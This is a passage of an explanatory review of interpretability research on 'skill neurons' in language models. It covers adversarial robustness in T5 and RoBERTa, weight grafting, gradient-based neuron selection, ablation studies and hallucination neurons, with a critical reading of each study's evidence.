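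The choice of attacks also favours T5. Boxin Wang and colleagues generated the word-level attacks against BERT and RoBERTa models and kept only examples that fooled all of them, which naturally pushes RoBERTa below 50%. Ackermann and Ohmer acknowledge that this probably explains T5's advantage. It can't be the only factor, because ELECTRA, which was not used to create the attacks, averaged 41.7% on the full benchmark against 50.2% for RoBERTa-large. But in the same tests, with ordinary fine-tuning and hundreds of examples per task, T5-large beat RoBERTa-large by only two to six points on these three tasks.

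### Do the same neurons stay predictive?

In T5, Ackermann and Ohmer could search only the encoder, which reads the input, because the decoder, which writes the answer, has no activations at the prompt tokens. The encoder's best neurons matched the whole model's accuracy or fell slightly short. To test whether the models rely on their most predictive neurons, they set between 1% and 15% of the neurons to zero. They did not add noise because T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so the same noise would disturb the two models unequally. In both models, zeroing the most predictive neurons reduced accuracy more than zeroing random ones.

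They then ranked the neurons again on the adversarial data, with the same prompts and baseline activations. The ordinary and adversarial rankings had correlations of 0.57 to 0.84 in T5 and −0.01 to 0.07 in RoBERTa. Skill neurons seemed to keep working on adversarial text in T5 but not in RoBERTa.

Ackermann and Ohmer used a cross-suppression test to check whether the models also use the same neurons on ordinary and adversarial text. They silenced the neurons that were most predictive on ordinary QQP and measured accuracy on adversarial QQP, then did the reverse, and repeated this for the other tasks. In T5, both directions lowered accuracy more than silencing random neurons did. (They left out SST-2 for T5 because its adversarial accuracy was already below chance.) In RoBERTa, neither direction lowered accuracy more than random silencing, and sometimes the effect was smaller. They concluded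 that robustness may depend on a model's ability to activate the relevant skill neurons on adversarial text, and that attacks may work by disturbing those neurons.

The SST-2 result does not fit this explanation well. T5's rankings also correlate strongly on that task, but its adversarial accuracy is the same as RoBERTa's. Keeping the same predictive neurons is therefore not enough to make a model robust. The comparison also covers only two models, which differ in architecture, pre-training and size, and any of these differences could explain the contrast on the other two tasks.

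Cross-suppression also provides little information about RoBERTa, whose accuracy is below 50% on all three adversarial sets. If an attack changes a skill neuron's activation and this causes the model to predict the wrong label, the model still depends on that neuron, but silencing it would raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. One can't tell from accuracy alone whether RoBERTa has stopped using its skill neurons or still uses them and makes errors because of them.

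### Luck and silent neurons

With so few adversarial examples, some neurons will look predictive by chance. RoBERTa-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and T5-base's encoder has the same number. If each neuron's predictions were random, its accuracy on $n$ examples with balanced labels would have a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, which is 4.1 points for 148 examples and 5.7 for 78. The most extreme of 36,864 independent neurons would typically be about 4.2 standard deviations from 50%. Since a neuron whose predictions are mostly wrong also counts as predictive, that neuron's predictivity would be around 67% on the larger sets and 74% on a set of 78.

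This estimate is rough, because taking the best of 100 prompt tokens raises the lucky score, averaging over five prompts lowers it, and real neurons are not independent. Ackermann and Ohmer noticed that the most predictive neurons on adversarial data were more accurate than the model, and suggested that the model might not be relying on them. The estimate raises another possibility, that many of these neurons scored well by chance. Chance matters much less in the 2022 experiments, where the validation set for SST-2 had 13,470 examples and the same calculation gives a lucky score of about 52%.

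Chance can't explain the high correlations in T5, though, because random scores would make the two rankings agree less. A better explanation may be that most of T5's neurons are inactive most of the time. Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that only about 3% of activations in T5-base are above zero for a given input. A neuron that stays at zero throughout a task always predicts the same label, so on balanced data its predictivity is exactly one half, the lowest possible, with or without an attack. If half of the neurons stayed at zero, the two rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.75 even if the other half were in random order.

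Ackermann and Ohmer recognized this problem and rescaled the correlations to allow for T5's generally higher values. The match between ordinary and adversarial data was still unusually high. But the rescaling compares it with matches between different tasks, which have different prompts. The ordinary and adversarial versions of a task share a prompt, so they probably also share more silent neurons. Recalculating the correlations without the silent neurons would show whether they explain the match. The suppression tests need a similar control, because most neurons in a random selection from T5 are already inactive, and suppressing them changes nothing.

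Sparse activity might cause T5's robustness. When Li and colleagues forced Transformers to use still fewer neurons at a time, the models became less sensitive to corrupted inputs. Corruption is not the same as a targeted attack, and Ackermann and Ohmer treat the connection as an open question. Still, sparsity could explain both T5's greater robustness and its more consistent rankings, without one causing the other.

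No later study appears to test the link directly. The closest is *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024), which examines whether skill neurons remain useful when the wording around a task changes. On PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, a classifier built from neurons found in one context worked almost as well when the instructions or worked examples changed, but much worse when the answer words did. Wang and colleagues had found more stability, with random answer words barely changing RoBERTa's rankings. None of these wording changes was an attack. Ackermann and Ohmer proposed a more direct experiment, which is to find a prompt that activates the same skill neurons on ordinary and adversarial text, then transfer it to other tasks of the same type. If their explanation is right, the prompt should make the model more robust on those tasks too.

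## Reuse and criticism of the idea in larger models

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) argued that skill neurons do not properly locate a skill, because a neuron's activation depends on the input and on a large share of the model's other weights. They wanted a small set of specific weights that accounts for the whole task. They also pointed out that Wang and colleagues had studied prompt-tuned models, whose weights never change, and not models after ordinary fine-tuning.

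### Grafting

Panigrahi and colleagues, at Princeton, fine-tune a model and then copy a few of the new weights back into the original:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ holds the pre-trained weights, $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$ the fine-tuned ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mask $\gamma$ has a 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each that keeps its pre-trained value. If three weights go from (0.2, −0.5, 1.0) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.9) in fine-tuning and the mask is (0, 1, 0), the grafted model has (0.2, 0.4, 1.0). The search for a good mask starts with the weights that moved furthest and then adjusts the selection with 100 steps of gradient descent on the task. Without that adjustment, a mask this small does much worse.

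On RoBERTa-base, fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on all 12 tasks with large training sets. Five or six neurons have about that many weights, though the mask can select weights anywhere in the network. Accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 92%, while QNLI fell from 88.0% to 84.7% and MNLI from 81.8% to 78.0%. With small training sets, three of 13 tasks fell slightly below 95%. Measuring recovery as a share of the full score slightly overstates the method's success, since guessing already scores 50% on QNLI. Relative to that baseline, the graft recovers 91% of the gain on QNLI.

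The objection to skill neurons also applies in part to grafting, because the grafted weights need the rest of the model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of their pre-trained values, even a mask that kept 90% of the weights failed without retraining. Grafting locates the change that fine-tuning made, but the ability itself still depends on the whole network. Grafting also cannot locate a skill in a prompt-tuned model, because prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged.

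Skill neurons also mattered when Wang and colleagues used adapters or BitFit, which partly answers the point about fine-tuning. But these methods freeze the neurons' weights too, and the 2022 paper has no test on a fully fine-tuned model.

Grafting also depends on how the model was trained. The main results come from plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a more common training algorithm, they found no small set of weights that worked well, possibly because AdamW tends to move many weights by similar amounts. Small grafts worked again once they added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved, $0.001\,\lVert\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}-\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}\rVert_1$, to discourage unnecessary changes. A model trained on several tasks at once with AdamW needed no penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that learning several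 tasks together pushes a model to keep the tasks separate.

In a model trained on eight tasks together, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, though those for similar tasks overlapped somewhat more, much as similar tasks have similar skill neurons. Grafting one task's weights mostly helped that task and closely related ones. Keeping the regions separate also reduced forgetting. With ordinary training, RoBERTa's accuracy on QNLI dropped from 88.0% to 67.5% after it learned AG News and SST-2. It dropped only to 86.5% when training on each new task could change only the weights in that task's region that were not in any earlier task's region.

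### Correlating neurons with any measure

Wang's group has extended the method beyond classification labels. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (November 2025), Yixiu Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied it to a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. Each token in Qwen can draw only on earlier tokens, so they put the 20-token soft prompt after the instruction, whereas RoBERTa's prompt came before the sentence.

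They also replaced the yes-or-no test with the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activation at a prompt token and any number attached to the example. That number can be a label or the model's loss, which is high when the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. They describe this as a strict generalisation of the 2022 method, but the two scores can rank neurons differently even on a two-label task, because correlation depends on how far each activation is from the average, while the earlier score depends only on which side of the average it falls.

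The formula for combining prompt tokens may contain an error. As written, it takes a neuron's highest correlation across all the tokens before taking the absolute value. A neuron with a correlation of −0.8 at one token and 0.1 at the others would therefore score 0.1, although the 2022 method was designed to keep such reversed neurons.

The first experiment adapted Skill-Mix, a test in which a model writes text that displays named skills. GPT-4 wrote question-and-answer pairs that called for either spatial reasoning or metaphor, and the team found neurons whose activations clearly differed between the two. However, questions about boxes and tables use different words from questions about metaphors, so the activations could differ by topic rather than by skill. The paper's sample pair also has a wrong answer, which places a ball to the right of a table because the ball is to the right of a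 box on the table.

HANS, the dataset in the second experiment, contains sentence pairs designed to detect models that use shortcuts in inference. One shortcut, lexical overlap, is to assume that a sentence entails any other made of the same words, for example that "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". The team looked for neurons that separated the pairs built around this shortcut from the rest. The ten best had correlations of at least about 0.43, while most neurons were close to zero. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only 18% of the variance, and a model could distinguish these pairs from the others without using the shortcut itself.

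The third experiment is the most interesting because the team did not specify in advance what the method should find. On multiple-choice arithmetic questions from the BIG-bench collection, the team correlated activations with the model's loss and read the ten questions on which the best neuron was least active. All ten were multiplications that one could answer from the last digit alone. For example, the product of 56,510 and 52,373 must end in 0, and 2,959,598,230 was the only option shown that did. The neuron's activations also differed between questions with and without this shortcut across the dataset.

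This doesn't prove that Qwen uses the last digit, because the neuron may track some other feature that makes these questions easy. The paper's abstract says that the method detects neurons that "drive known skills", but the limitations section says that the experiments test only correlation, and it leaves causation to future work.

### Gradients in place of activations

In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, Xin Zhao, Zehui Jiang and Naoki Yoshinaga of the University of Tokyo searched for skill neurons in larger models using a different measure, how much the probability of an answer changes when a neuron's activation changes. They shifted activations in small steps. For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the probability changed almost linearly with activation for 97% of the sampled neurons in Llama2-7B, but for only 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The slope of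 this relationship is the neuron's empirical gradient.

Measuring slopes directly takes 100 runs of the model for each neuron and question, so they estimate them from one ordinary gradient calculation:

$$\hat g = \frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\cdot \mathrm{sign}(a)$$

where $p$ is the answer's probability and $a$ the activation. The estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured slopes in Llama2-7B and 0.59 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The sign term is puzzling. The paper explains the straight lines as a first-order approximation, and by that reasoning the slope should simply be $\partial p/\partial a$. The correction would make sense if the experiments had moved activations away from zero instead of simply adding to them.

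To turn slopes into answers, they compute each neuron's slope for every answer option. If the correct option usually had the highest slope in training, the neuron votes for the option with the highest slope on new questions. If it usually had the lowest, the neuron votes for the lowest. The majority wins, and a validation set determines how many neurons take part. They tested this on 22 multiple-choice tasks with Llama2-7B, and on six of those tasks with four other models: Llama3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Llama2-70B. For comparison, they also built classifiers from activations, following Wang and colleagues. These are the accuracies for Llama3.1-8B, in per cent:

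| Task | Model's own answers | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of names (NER) | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| News topics (AG News) | 77.0 | 88.3 | 81.2 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 50.0 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 67.4 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Spotting hallucinations (HaluEval) | 67.4 | 80.7 | 79.8 |
| Facts in five languages (mLAMA) | 76.2 | 78.1 | 78.5 |

The activation method did better than the gradient method in 15 of 24 comparisons across four models, did worse in eight and tied in one. The gradient method usually did better on facts and common sense. The activation method was only a baseline, but its results are useful evidence that the original idea also works in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On Llama2-70B, the team ran only the gradient method, which beat the model's own answers on all six tasks by 1 to 7 points.

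Beating the model's own answers is an easy test, though, because the classifiers learned from at least a thousand labelled examples, while the model had only an instruction and sometimes a few worked examples. The model's 50.0% on PAWS is what it would score by always giving the same answer, and a classifier can gain a lot just by correcting such a bias. The 2022 comparison was fairer because its model had a prompt tuned on the same task.

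Across all 22 tasks with worked examples, Llama2-7B's answers were right 51.0% of the time on average, and the gradient vote was right 64.1% of the time. A random forest, a more elaborate classifier, scored exactly 100% on eight tasks. These perfect scores are hard to believe, because the tasks include guessing how many stars a customer gave a product and picking the year in which a fact was true, on which the model itself scored 26%. The scores look more like the result of leaked answers, or of testing on the training data, than evidence of how neurons work together.

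For 18 of the 22 tasks, the gradient vote worked best with 256 or fewer of Llama2-7B's 352,256 neurons. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* interprets the larger numbers for factual tasks as a sign that facts involve more neurons. But the best number changes greatly with the prompt, so it is probably a poor measure of how many neurons a skill occupies. For one set of factual questions, it was 4,096 with worked examples and four without them, and for common-sense questions it fell from 8,192 to 16.

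The chosen neurons were also replaceable. When the team built classifiers from successively lower-ranked groups of 64 neurons, accuracy declined only gradually, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than guessing. The gradients showed that most neurons had some effect on the output and that no small group accounted for most of the total. These results make it harder to attribute a skill to a few special neurons. Some of this spread across neurons may come from the method, however, because a gradient depends on all the later layers as well as the earlier ones. By Panigrahi's standard, it therefore locates a skill even less precisely than an activation does.

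### Switching parts off

Neither extension tests whether a larger model needs its skill neurons for a task. Several other studies have disabled parts of larger models, but none chose those parts using Wang's ranking, so they are at best indirect tests of skill neurons.

The earliest, *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, dates from 2024 and cites the 2022 paper only in passing. Yongqi Leng and Deyi Xiong of Tianjin University scored each neuron in Llama-2-7B by $\lvert a\,\partial L/\partial a\rvert$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is the task loss. This score estimates how much silencing the neuron would change the loss. When they silenced the top 10% of neurons, average accuracy on six classification tasks fell from 87.7% to 76.0%, compared with 84.8% when they silenced random neurons. On six text-generation tasks, the average score fell from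 45.6 to 32.0, compared with 42.3 for random neurons.

Some difference was to be expected, because the score estimates the damage from silencing. On its own, the score can't distinguish a neuron needed for one task from one needed for every task. The training experiment is more informative. Updating only the top 10% of neurons raised classification accuracy from 53.3% to 83.2%, while updating a random 10% raised it to 54.8%. Bloom, another model with about 7 billion parameters, showed the same trends.

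Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied attention heads, the separate units of the attention step. The 2022 experiments had left these out. They disabled random sets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and fit a regression that assumes only a few heads matter and that their effects add up. Finding five heads for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B took 100 evaluations, while choosing five by testing heads one at a time would take 5,120. Disabling those five of the model's 1,024 heads lowered the score on GSM8K by 40.6 points and the average of four general tests by 1.0. Disabling five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the five selected heads lowered the score by 60.5 points.

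The heads are necessary but not sufficient, since keeping them and disabling most of the others gave poor results. Their apparent specialisation is also partly a product of the selection, because Bair and colleagues first excluded "universal" heads, which affect many tasks. Disabling one of these lowers mathematics scores by 81 points and general scores by 38. They conclude that capabilities are localised in heads "rather than individual neurons", but they didn't disable any neurons, so their experiments can't support that contrast. They cite grafting but not skill neurons.

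Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, come closer to a challenge, although they too mention skill neurons only in a list of earlier work. They asked whether models have dedicated neurons for academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, and for languages and code. With $M_d$ as a neuron's average absolute activation on domain $d$, its share for that domain is

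$$\sigma_d = \frac{M_d}{\sum_{d'} M_{d'}}$$

Among 939,008 neurons in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none had a share above 60% for any of four subjects, where 25% for each would mean no preference. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. When the four domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code, 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed the 60% threshold. Disabling the 2% of neurons in Mistral-7B with the strongest preference for Chinese raised its loss on Chinese text by 8.58 more than disabling random neurons did, but its loss on English text by only 0.013 more.

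The result shows that information can be easy to read from a network even when no separate set of neurons carries it. It does not rule out skill neurons for subjects, however, because the share, like the selectivity index that Wang and colleagues criticised, misses neurons whose activation differs only slightly but reliably between subjects.

The subject neurons weren't entirely interchangeable either. Disabling the 2% of neurons chosen for a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 (presumably 12 to 18 percentage points) and on the other subjects by 0.03 to 0.08. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern flat and say the first drop was at most 2.4 times the second, but these ranges imply a ratio of at least 3.9 in one model. Part of the pattern comes from the elementary science neurons, because disabling them lowered accuracy on every subject.

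*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar divide in earlier research, which found neurons that language tasks depend on but had mixed results with reasoning. The paper's method compares pairs of nearly identical inputs that need different answers, which makes it harder to mistake a neuron that responds to a topic for one that helps with a task.

The most useful criticism for future work on skill neurons comes from research on hallucination neurons, which are a different kind of neuron. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2025 claim that a handful of neurons can be used to detect when a model is making something up. They trained a classifier on neurons from Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, with a penalty that forced it to use very few of them. Using eight of Gemma's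 348,160 neurons, the classifier ranked a hallucinated biomedical answer above a correct one 97% of the time. On open web questions, it did so only 63% of the time.

Other neurons could have served the same purpose. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Resampling the training data changed much of the selection, and a classifier with a milder penalty gave its highest weights to mostly different neurons. No neuron was selected for all three datasets. Cavus and colleagues conclude that a claim to have detected a behaviour and a claim to have located it need separate evidence.

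Their causal evidence is weaker than they suggest. Silencing the selected neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, and silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The significance test compares 49.6% with 47.2%, so it doesn't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. The drop is also odd, because one might expect a model to become more accurate without its hallucination neurons.

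They credit Wang and colleagues with checking whether similar tasks share important neurons, which the 2025 work on hallucination did not do. The 2022 method is also less affected by correlated neurons. It scores every neuron separately, so two neurons that carry the same signal both rank high, whereas a classifier limited to a few neurons may arbitrarily keep one and drop the other. But a high rank doesn't show that a neuron is the only or even the main place where a model holds the information. The 2022 experiments did not measure how strongly the top skill neurons correlate with one another, a measurement that would show how many separate signals the ranking contains.
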